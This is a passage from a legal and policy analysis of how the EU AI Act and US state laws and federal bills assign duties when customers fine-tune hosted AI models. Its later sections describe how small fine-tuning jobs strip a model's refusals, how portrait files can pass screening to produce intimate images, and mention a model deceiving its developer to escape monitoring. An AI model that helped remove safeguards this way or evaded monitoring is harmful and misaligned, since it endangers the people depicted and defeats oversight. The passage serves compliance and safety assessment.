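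Paragraph 30 of the notice is harder to fit with this reading. Under it, if versions of a model have different training data, each needs its own summary, limited to the data used for the change. Applied literally to a service on the scale that OpenAI reported in 2024, this rule would mean hundreds of thousands of public summaries, most of them each covering one company's files. The paragraph makes more sense for versions that a developer sells generally, such as one specialised in coding, but the Commission does not draw that distinction.

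A cautious developer can address the doubt by stating in the template's optional comments, if this is true, that customers tune versions on their own data and that none of this data trains the base model. If the developer uses customers' files to improve the model it sells to everyone, the files no longer serve one customer's specific purpose, and the developer should describe them in the summary. Prompts that people send to a tuned model count as user data under section 2.4 if the developer trains its general model on them.

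Further training of the general model can also require an updated summary, every six months or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. One customer's file would rarely change the reported amount of data, because the template has only three ranges for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

Preparing the summary is compulsory, but signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code sets out detailed commitments on the other duties. Signing it does not prove compliance. According to recital 41 of the amending regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its duties.

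### Continuous duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack. The developer has to keep doing this work throughout the model's life, including after customers start tuning it.

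The code's chapter on safety and security is meant to help developers carry out these duties. It is unconfirmed how well the chapter requires their safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, so a developer's duties for customers' versions have to be worked out from the Act and the Commission's guidelines. The developer could assess only the base model, every customer's version separately, or classes of similar versions.

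Assessing only the base model takes the least work, but a developer that sells fine-tuning would then be ignoring a change that it helped to make. Developers rely partly on a model's refusals when they decide that it is safe enough to release, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. If the developer also tests a copy with the refusals removed, it gets a rough idea of the worst that a small fine-tuning job could bring out. Recital 114 of the Act calls for measures along the entire lifecycle, and the Commission's reasoning about very large modifications implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

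Assessing every version in full is impractical, and the European Commission does not clearly require it. If a full evaluation took one person one day, evaluating the results of 300,000 fine-tuning jobs would take about 1,400 working years. The Commission's guidelines call for an assessment of "each model", but they also treat all stages of a model's development as one model. Most tuned versions are also too limited in reach to pose systemic risk, which the Act defines in terms of significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale. But an exceptional version, such as one without refusals, could contribute to a large cyberattack if one capable attacker used it, and an average result across thousands of retailers' models would not reveal that version.

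The most defensible approach is to assess fine-tuned versions by class and run a short automatic test on each version. The Commission accepts a combination of ongoing measures and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, as long as they are effective and proportionate to the risk. Opening a model to fine-tuning is surely a key decision. Before that, the developer could tune the model in the ways customers will be able to, using harmless files, harmful files written to get past data screening, and graders that reward bad answers. It would then evaluate these versions fully, and do so again whenever it added a training method or changed the base model.

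Each customer's version would normally get only a short test, like the one OpenAI described, which covers 13 categories of harm. The developer would evaluate a version fully if it failed that test, if the customer worked in a sensitive field such as virology, or if the developer's own staff had built it. The Commission has not endorsed this division, so a developer that adopts it should record why its trial versions are a fair sample of what customers produce. If a cloud company runs the fine-tuning jobs, the developer can do the trials itself but needs the cloud company for the short tests of customers' versions.

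Developers must report incidents to the EU immediately, according to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The customer will often be the first to notice a problem with a tuned model, perhaps because one of its users complains. The developer remains responsible for the report, so customers and any separate host need a quick way to contact it.

The developer must secure both the model and the physical infrastructure. Full fine-tuning produces a complete set of weights for each job, and the developer must protect each set as carefully as the original.

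### What the customer owes for its product

Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service as well as to those that sell one. A retailer that builds a chatbot on its tuned model and runs it on its own website is therefore both the chatbot's provider and its deployer. It would be only a deployer if it bought the finished chatbot from a software company.

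Under Article 50, the provider of a system that talks to people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes it as covering systems placed on the market after that date. A customer with an older chatbot should not rely on this description, because the amending regulation's preamble gives older systems extra time only for marking their output, and displaying a notice costs very little.

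Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, according to Mayer Brown. A provider that is unsure whether an agent will deal with people must build in disclosure wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Recital 38 of the amending regulation limits the extra four months to those older systems, although Mayer Brown gives December as the general starting date. A customer that launched a chatbot in October 2026 would have had to mark its output from the start.

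The guidelines allow some exceptions, including strictly technical industrial tools whose output goes to a few professionals and stays within the company. The retailer's complaint sorter might qualify if only a few employees see its labels, but the public chatbot would not. If the marking happens inside the model, the customer depends on the host to provide it and should check that it still works after tuning.

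Deployers have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Under the guidelines' broad definition, a realistic picture of an event that could have happened may count as a deepfake even if the people in it do not exist. A customer that tunes an image model for advertising may therefore have to label some of its pictures.

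Breaching the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code is also voluntary, but it gives signatories a recognised way to document what they do.

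Providers and deployers must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, although the Act has specified since July 2026 that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If the customer's system ranks job applicants or has another use on the Act's high-risk list, much heavier duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

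The customer and the developer usually have different regulators. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying model. If a retailer's tuned chatbot gives dangerous answers, a national authority may investigate the retailer while the AI Office questions the developer.

### The ban on intimate and child abuse imagery

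From 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It also bans systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* points out that the ban covers "nudifier" apps and also general-purpose generative AI that lacks reasonable safeguards.

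Under Recital 12 of the amending regulation, a provider can break the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material. It can also break the ban by offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material. Safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. To be adequate, they must also match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the political agreement, mentions only "reasonable safety measures", which makes the test sound easier than it is.

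Hosted fine-tuning is particularly difficult to police for image models because data screening can miss harmful tuning. A customer could upload 20 ordinary portraits of a colleague and tune a model to reproduce her face. Screening would find nothing wrong with the portraits. The base model might refuse to make nude images of a stranger, but if the tuning weakened that refusal, the customer would have a system for making intimate pictures of an identifiable woman.

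A host might argue that the ban does not apply to it because it supplies a model, while Article 5 concerns systems. This argument is plausible if the host offers only an API that customers connect to their own software, since the customer is then the provider of the finished system. It is much weaker if the host also offers a web page where customers can try their tuned model. Recital 12 mentions providers that keep effective control "through a platform or a web interface", and suggests that they could follow up reports of misuse. A host that controls every request should plan on being covered by the ban.

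The host might also argue that fine-tuning changes the model too much for the host to be held responsible. Under the recital, providers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards "without significant technical modification". That wording helps a developer when someone else has privately retrained its downloadable model. But a host makes the modification itself, for payment, so it can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

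The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and output, restricting use and detecting abuse. For the portraits, the output filter is likely to matter most, because the host can run it separately from the tuned model, so the customer's training does not alter it. The host could also require evidence of consent before accepting a training file that consists mainly of images of one person's face. If the host learns of misuse, it must take reasonable corrective action, which on a hosted platform can include switching off the tuned model.

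Testing safeguards needs separate legal advice, because a host that tries to make its model produce child abuse material could be committing an offence. Recital 13 accepts such testing to assess compliance, but only where national law provides a defence.

The customer must provide safeguards too if it offers its own image system to others. As a deployer, it breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency whose tuned model accidentally produced a nude picture of an actor would not breach Article 5, although it might break other laws.

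### When the customer becomes the model's provider

In the rare case that the customer becomes the provider of the modified model, its technical documentation describes only the change, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data used for the change. The summary also names the original model and links to that model's summary if there is one. The customer can manage this paperwork because it chose the data and can get the other information it needs from the host's record of the job. A customer outside the EU must also appoint a representative.

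If the base model has systemic risk, Article 55 also applies in full, and the customer's notification to the European Commission must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The customer may argue that its version does not present systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and meet all the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so the host's runtime filter would not exempt the customer. The filter would only count as one of the customer's measures for reducing the risk.

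Such a customer would have to evaluate and secure a model whose weights it cannot inspect or move. In practice, the host would have to do most of this work, while the customer would answer to the Commission for the result. The customer should not start the fine-tuning run until the host has agreed to do the security work, allow thorough evaluations and pass on incident reports.

### Older models and the first enforcement

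Several models that customers have been able to tune, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out before 2 August 2025. Their developer has until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If by then it can no longer find some of the information for the training summary, or can do so only with disproportionate effort, it must identify and justify the gaps. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and Google's tunable Gemini 3 models came out too late for the 2027 deadline to apply. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises companies to check the date for each model separately.

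Tuning an older model in 2026 does not appear to bring the deadline forward, because the Commission treats later development by the provider as part of the same model. A customer that became a provider through a very large modification would presumably have no grace period, since its version would be new to the market. The 2027 deadline will come too late to help some customers, because Microsoft plans to shut down tuned versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2027, four months before the documentation for that model is due.

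The Commission began using its enforcement powers within weeks of gaining them, but sources disagree about when it sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more convincing because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported requests to more than 30 companies on 26 August. 29 August was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates a public post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, to that weekend, so Mondaq probably mistook the date of the announcement for the date the requests were sent.

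Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about that summer's hacking incidents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

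None of these accounts mentions fine-tuning, and the incidents behind the safety questions involved the developers' own agents during tests, not customers' models. The questions about monitoring come closest to covering fine-tuned models. A developer that described how it monitors its general service but left out thousands of fine-tuned versions would be giving an incomplete answer, which the Commission can fine under Article 101.

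## Finding the responsible developer under US state laws and federal bills

American legislators usually place duties on the "developer" of an AI model, but each law and bill defines the word differently. Under the state laws on the most powerful models, the company that trained the base model is still the developer after a customer tunes it, and the customer almost never becomes one. Under a California law on training data, however, even a very cheap fine-tuning job can make the customer a developer. To apply any of these laws to a hosted job, a company has to establish who counts as the developer, whether the job creates a new developer, and whether the original developer's duties extend to the tuned copy.

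### SB 1047 and copies "controlled by" the developer

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with fine-tuned copies in more detail than the state laws that followed it. It remains the most explicit attempt to give the original developer duties for versions of its model that others make.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under section 22602(i), the developer was whoever "performs the initial training" of a covered model, and fine-tuning that met those thresholds counted as initial training.

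An ordinary customer would have been far below the bill's threshold. The bill's figures for a full training run imply a price of about $1 per 10^18 operations, so the job used earlier to illustrate the EU threshold, with 3.6 × 10^19 operations, would cost about $36 in computing. Even a customer whose job crossed the bill's threshold might not have become the developer, because the host performs the training on a hosted platform, and the definition did not mention people who order training from someone else.

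A modified copy below the threshold for a new covered model could still be a "covered model derivative". The term included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified other than by fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. Read literally, section 22602(f)(3) covers very few fine-tuned copies, because the fine-tuning must have used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, only jobs between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations meet both conditions, so the $36 job would produce neither a new covered model nor a derivative under that paragraph.

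The $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), describing an earlier version of the bill, listed copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations and mentioned no minimum cost. The condition makes sense in the definition of a new covered model, where it excludes cheap fine-tuning jobs. The drafters seem to have repeated it in the definition of a derivative, where it excludes copies that the definition was presumably meant to cover.

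A developer would have been unwise to rely on the mistake. Section 7 required courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer's safety protocol also had to manage the risk of enabling others to create derivatives, a requirement that would have had little effect if almost no customer's copy was a derivative. And a host normally runs a tuned model together with other software, such as a runtime filter, and that combination might have made the copy a derivative.

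Before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Section 22602(k) defines a full shutdown as stopping any covered model "controlled by a developer", "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", and the training of a covered model.

The bill does not define control, but hosted copies fit the phrase well. A shutdown means that the copy stops operating, and a developer that stores the tuned weights and answers every request on its own machines can stop the copy at any time. It cannot stop a copy that someone has downloaded, so the phrase covers only copies still within the developer's reach. The same phrase limits the duty to protect copies against unauthorised access and unsafe modification, a duty that also makes most sense for copies the developer holds.

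A developer that hosts a tuned model can shut it down by ceasing to serve it, even if the customer holds an encryption key that can lock the model. The bill does not require control to be exclusive. A developer might still argue that the customer controls the model, having ordered it and decided its purpose. Section 22604, on companies that rent out large computing clusters, does refer to models "under the customer's control" that run on someone else's machines. But a company that rents a cluster can bring its own weights and take them away again, whereas a customer of hosted fine-tuning never receives the weights.

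The phrase is harder to apply when the model runs on another company's cloud. OpenAI would control the tuned copies on Microsoft's Foundry platform in the relevant sense if its agreement with Microsoft let it require Microsoft to shut them down, but whether the agreement does so is unconfirmed.

Several other duties extended to derivatives. The developer had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours if they affected copies it controlled. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives, including those it did not control, from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its testing procedure had to cover derivatives and explain how it assessed the risks of later modifications. However, a developer that had filed a compliance statement for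 the original model did not have to file another when it first released a derivative. A host with thousands of customers could have met most of these duties through one set of tests and one shutdown mechanism. It could not have required customers to take on its liability as a condition of access, because the bill made such contract terms void.

### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

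California replaced the vetoed approach with a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with close copies. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

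| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states.

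A customer that creates a hosted fine-tuning job has arguably "initiated" training, even though the host carries it out. But in California and New York, the person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the 10^26 threshold. To reach it with a model of 200 billion active parameters, a customer would need about 83 trillion training tokens, roughly 30 times as many as under the EU's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk. Both states apply the same fixed threshold to everyone, unlike the EU's one-third test.

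The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A customer who fine-tunes a frontier model probably falls outside this definition, because the quoted words describe the computing power that the person uses, and the customer uses almost none. A weaker argument is that the original run's computing power counts toward the tuned copy, so anyone who trains that copy further trains a frontier model.

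Cloud companies are in a similar position to customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers under New York law. The firm's list does not mention fine-tuning, but under the law's definition, a company that does a fine-tuning job of ordinary size is not a frontier developer either.

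#### Whose fine-tuning counts towards the total

In all three laws, the 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to cumulative compute from training and later fine-tuning but doesn't specify who must have done the fine-tuning, so it could be read to mean that anyone's fine-tuning counts.

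The phrase has two possible readings on a hosted platform. The developer may be the one applying the fine-tuning, since it runs the job, in which case the compute counts towards its total for that version. Or the customer may be applying it, using the developer's machines as a tool, in which case the compute does not count towards the developer's total. The choice makes no difference for ordinary jobs. If a developer trained a model with 9.99 × 10^25 operations, just short of the 10^26 threshold, it would take about 2,800 jobs of 3.6 × 10^19 operations to make up the gap, and no single copy would reach the threshold because each customer's job produces a separate one. The wording matters more for the developer's own work after the original training run, all of which clearly counts.

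A bigger uncertainty for customers is whether the models they can tune are frontier models. Developers rarely publish training compute, and the smaller models on offer, such as GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, may well have been trained with less than 10^26 operations. The three laws impose almost no obligations for models below that threshold, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents anyway. The threshold could also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14*.

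#### Whether the developer's duties extend to the tuned copy

The three laws do not mention derivatives or require a developer to be able to shut a model down. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted this difference from SB 1047 in its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53. That draft would have required a developer to disclose whether it could shut down models under its control. The enacted law does not include shutdown among the ten topics that a large developer's published safety framework must cover.

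The developer's duties still extend to fine-tuning in general. A developer that opens a frontier model to fine-tuning is deploying it, because to "deploy" a model includes making it available to others for "modification". The catastrophic risks the developer must manage, including those that arise from deployment, are foreseeable risks that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A large developer therefore has to consider what customers could train the model to do. The laws don't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate the frontier model as deployment. This exclusion might cover an early test programme, but not a service whose customers are building their own products.

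The developer's obligations for one particular copy are less clear. It must publish a transparency report before deploying "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A host seems to deploy a tuned copy when it makes that copy available to the customer, so whether this duty applies depends on what "substantially" means. None of the three laws defines the term, but a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it determines when a modification counts as substantial.

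This gives developers considerable freedom, but they must follow what they write. A developer that does not follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois, and up to $3 million for each later one. Someone judging whether a developer has met its duties should therefore read this part of its framework first. A sensible rule would require a new report if fine-tuning considerably increased catastrophic risk, for example by removing the model's refusals to help with biological weapons. A rule that did not cover customers' fine-tuned versions at all would be hard to reconcile with the definition of "deploy".

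The duty to report incidents is narrow. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". A tuned copy that the developer stores and runs probably counts as its model, because the copy retains all of the original training. But most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a routine check finds that a customer's copy has begun to answer dangerous questions, the developer does not have to report it for that reason alone.

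Developers must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that publishes a high refusal rate for its base model, knowing that cheap fine-tuning removes the refusals, would risk violating this rule if it let readers believe the figure applied to tuned copies. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Under section 1427(3) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may still argue that another person is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical incident. For example, it could blame a customer that hid harmful examples in a training file. That argument would not excuse the developer from reporting the incident or following its framework.

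Illinois will provide the best evidence of what developers do in practice. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's compliance every year, with access to all the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. If the developer has promised in its framework to test tuned copies, the auditor can check whether it did. Until the audits begin, a reviewer has to rely mostly on the developer's own account. The developer's ordinary transparency reports for Illinois are due from 2027, because only the framework and audit provisions start in 2028. Wilson Sonsini also describes these two start dates.

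### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI released since the start of 2022, with no compute threshold. Under section 3110, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system or service for use by members of the public. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

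Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) concludes that fine-tuning another company's model can bring a business under the law. Goodwin (2025) warns that this could extend the law to a "vast array" of businesses that use the leading models in their products.

A fine-tuning job that changes little should not count, because grammatically, fine-tuning is an example of an update that materially changes the system. This argument will seldom help a customer, however, because customers usually pay for fine-tuning to improve performance. For example, the job site Indeed cut its prompts by 80 per cent with a tuned model, a change that would be hard to describe as immaterial. A customer that wants to rely on the exception should keep test results comparing the base and tuned models.

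The better reading makes the customer the developer of the tuned service, even though the host runs the tuning job. The definition covers modification for use by the public, and on a hosted platform the customer decides whether the public will use the tuned version. The customer is also the only company that can describe its data properly. Under this reading, the original developer remains responsible for documenting the base model that it offers to the public.

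The customer must post documentation on its website before it makes the service available to Californians, and again before each later substantial modification. The law lists 12 items, including the data's source or owner, the number of data points (a general range is enough), whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, when it was collected, and how the developer cleaned it.

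The law is less clear about the base model's data. The customer must document the data used "by the developer" to train the system. If the customer is the developer, this suggests it must document only its own file. But the summary must cover the datasets used in developing the system, and a tuned model also depends on the base model's training data. The customer cannot describe data it has never seen, but it can describe its own file and link to the original developer's documentation. This would make sense to readers even if the law does not clearly require it.

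AB 2013 would normally not cover a tool for the customer's own employees, because members of the public do not use it. The retailer would therefore have to document its public chatbot but not its internal complaint sorter. The law also exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. It contains no penalty of its own, so the consequences of ignoring it are harder to predict than under the frontier laws.

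California's AB 2013 requires a self-serve customer to publish a description of the file it used for fine-tuning. Under the EU rules, though, an ordinary customer does not have to publish a training summary, and the original developer can probably leave the customer's file out of its own summary.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it started, so the duties described in older guides to the "Colorado AI Act" never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the old one was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

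The new law covers automated technology of any size that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services among the areas covered. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law no longer includes the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

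Colorado's law requires a company that uses such technology to tell people beforehand, keep records for three years and give plain-language explanations, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. It also gives people rights to correct information and to meaningful human review. The customer has these duties because it uses the system, whether it tuned the model or bought a finished product.

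It is unconfirmed whether tuning also makes the customer a developer under the new law, and what the developer of a general-purpose model owes when a customer puts a tuned copy to such a use. The state's attorney general was due to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 that may settle both points. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, so neither company can count on a contract to shift the risk.

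### Federal bills and preemption

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025, would create a federal version of product liability, the law that makes producers pay for harm from defective products. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer over a defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, as could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

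Under section 102 of the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would count as a developer if it made "a substantial modification" or intentionally misused the system contrary to its intended use, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The definition of a developer also includes anyone who designs, produces or owns the product, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, so the original developer would normally remain one too.

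A customer's liability for hosted fine-tuning depends largely on whether the modification must be unauthorised. The National Law Review describes deployers as potentially liable for "unauthorized modifications or misuse". If that is the test, a customer that follows the platform's rules is unlikely to be liable, because the original developer sells fine-tuning and so authorises the change. The committee's summary contains no such limit. Without one, a customer whose tuning considerably changed the model's behaviour could be liable as a developer even though the host had approved the file and run the job.

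The original developer could not easily avoid liability by blaming the customer. In ordinary product liability cases, a manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone altered the product after sale in a way it could not foresee. A developer that sold the fine-tuning service and ran the fine-tuning itself would struggle to make that argument, unless the customer had deliberately hidden what it was doing.

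According to the National Law Review, a customer sued as a deployer under the bill could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and able to pay. A customer that itself counted as a developer would presumably lose this protection for its own modification. The bill would also limit contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably restrict liability. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would make a deployer liable as a developer after a "material and substantial change" to the product.

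On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose duties depend on the developer's size. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* warns that federal bills could preempt (override) the state rules or add to them. How the FRONTIER Act would treat a customer's fine-tuned copy is unconfirmed.

President Trump also tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy, and told the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of those laws. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* observes that the order does not address liability for harm from AI products. An executive order also cannot repeal a state statute, so either the task force has to persuade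 a court or Congress has to pass a law.

No federal statute overriding these state laws is confirmed as of December 2026. Companies should therefore prepare for the New York, Illinois and Colorado laws to take effect on 1 January 2027, and check for court orders shortly before that date. New York and Illinois let a developer meet state duties by following a federal standard that the state has approved. However, New York's option covers only incident reports, and Illinois will approve a standard only if it also requires independent audits.

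### A bank with 50,000 support chats

Suppose a bank with customers in all four states fine-tunes a closed model on 50,000 of its support chats. In January 2027 it puts the resulting chatbot on its public website. The original developer hosts the fine-tuning job, trained the base model with more than 10^26 operations, and has revenue above $500 million.

If a chat averages 600 tokens and the host runs through the file three times, the model trains on 90 million tokens. With 200 billion active parameters, that training takes about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/900,000 of the 10^26 threshold. It costs about $108 at the compute price implied by SB 1047. The bank is therefore not a frontier developer in any of the three states.

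The bank is very probably a developer under AB 2013, because it has tuned the model to answer its customers better and offers the result to the public. Its documentation could state that the file contains about 50,000 support chats from the bank's own records and that the chats include personal information. It could also state when the chats took place, how the bank removed account numbers, and when training began. The bank should draft this before it uploads the file, so that it can still choose other data if it would be embarrassed to disclose that it trained its chatbot on customers' conversations.

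Colorado's law does not cover the chatbot while it only explains card fees and opening hours. If the bank lets it assess loan applicants and staff rely on its assessment, the bank will have to give notice, keep records, explain decisions and offer human review, even if the fine-tuning is the same. Holland & Knight mentions special provisions for creditors, so the bank should check which of these duties change for a lender.

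| Law or bill | What the bank must do | What the original developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nothing | Would have had to take reasonable care over the copy, be able to shut it down, and report incidents within 72 hours, if the copy counted as a derivative |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Cover the risks of fine-tuning in its framework; publish a report if the copy is a substantially modified version; report critical incidents within 15 days |
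| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | The same, but report within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Publish transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement from 2027; publish a framework and undergo audits from 2028 |
| California AB 2013 | Publish documentation of the chats before launch and before each substantial modification | Publish documentation for the base model |
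| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nothing for general support; notice, records, explanations and human review if the chatbot influences lending | Unconfirmed for a general-purpose model |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Could be liable as a developer if the tuning is a substantial modification | Could be liable for defects in design or warnings |

The frontier laws would do little to help the bank's customers after a smaller failure. Suppose the chatbot wrongly assures a customer that a suspicious transfer is safe, and she loses $20,000. The loss is far too small to be a critical safety incident, so the developer has nothing to report under the frontier laws. She would have to rely on existing consumer and liability law unless Congress passed the AI LEAD Act and it covered this kind of loss. In court, the developer would probably blame the bank's chats for the bad advice, and the bank would respond that the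 developer had trained and tested the model. Both would need the training file, the test results and a record of the conversation.

If the bank tunes the model on another company's cloud, the duties in the table stay with the same two companies, as long as the cloud company only hosts the model. But the cloud company would have the training file and handle the chatbot's traffic, so the original developer may depend on the cloud company or the bank to learn of a critical incident. The developer could have 72 hours to report the incident once it knows enough to believe that one has occurred.

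## How much safety is lost when customers fine-tune

Several of developers' and customers' duties depend on how far fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. Experiments have consistently found that deliberate misuse can severely weaken them. A handful of harmful training examples has removed nearly all of a closed model's refusals, for less than a dollar. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, some models became much more likely to help with harmful requests, some hardly changed, and a few scored as safer than before.

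Researchers measure lost safety with two kinds of test, and a model can pass one and fail the other. In a refusal test, they send the model harmful requests, such as one for malware, and count how many it fulfils. In a misalignment test, they ask innocent questions, such as how to make money quickly, and count the answers that are malicious or that recommend something illegal or unethical.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023

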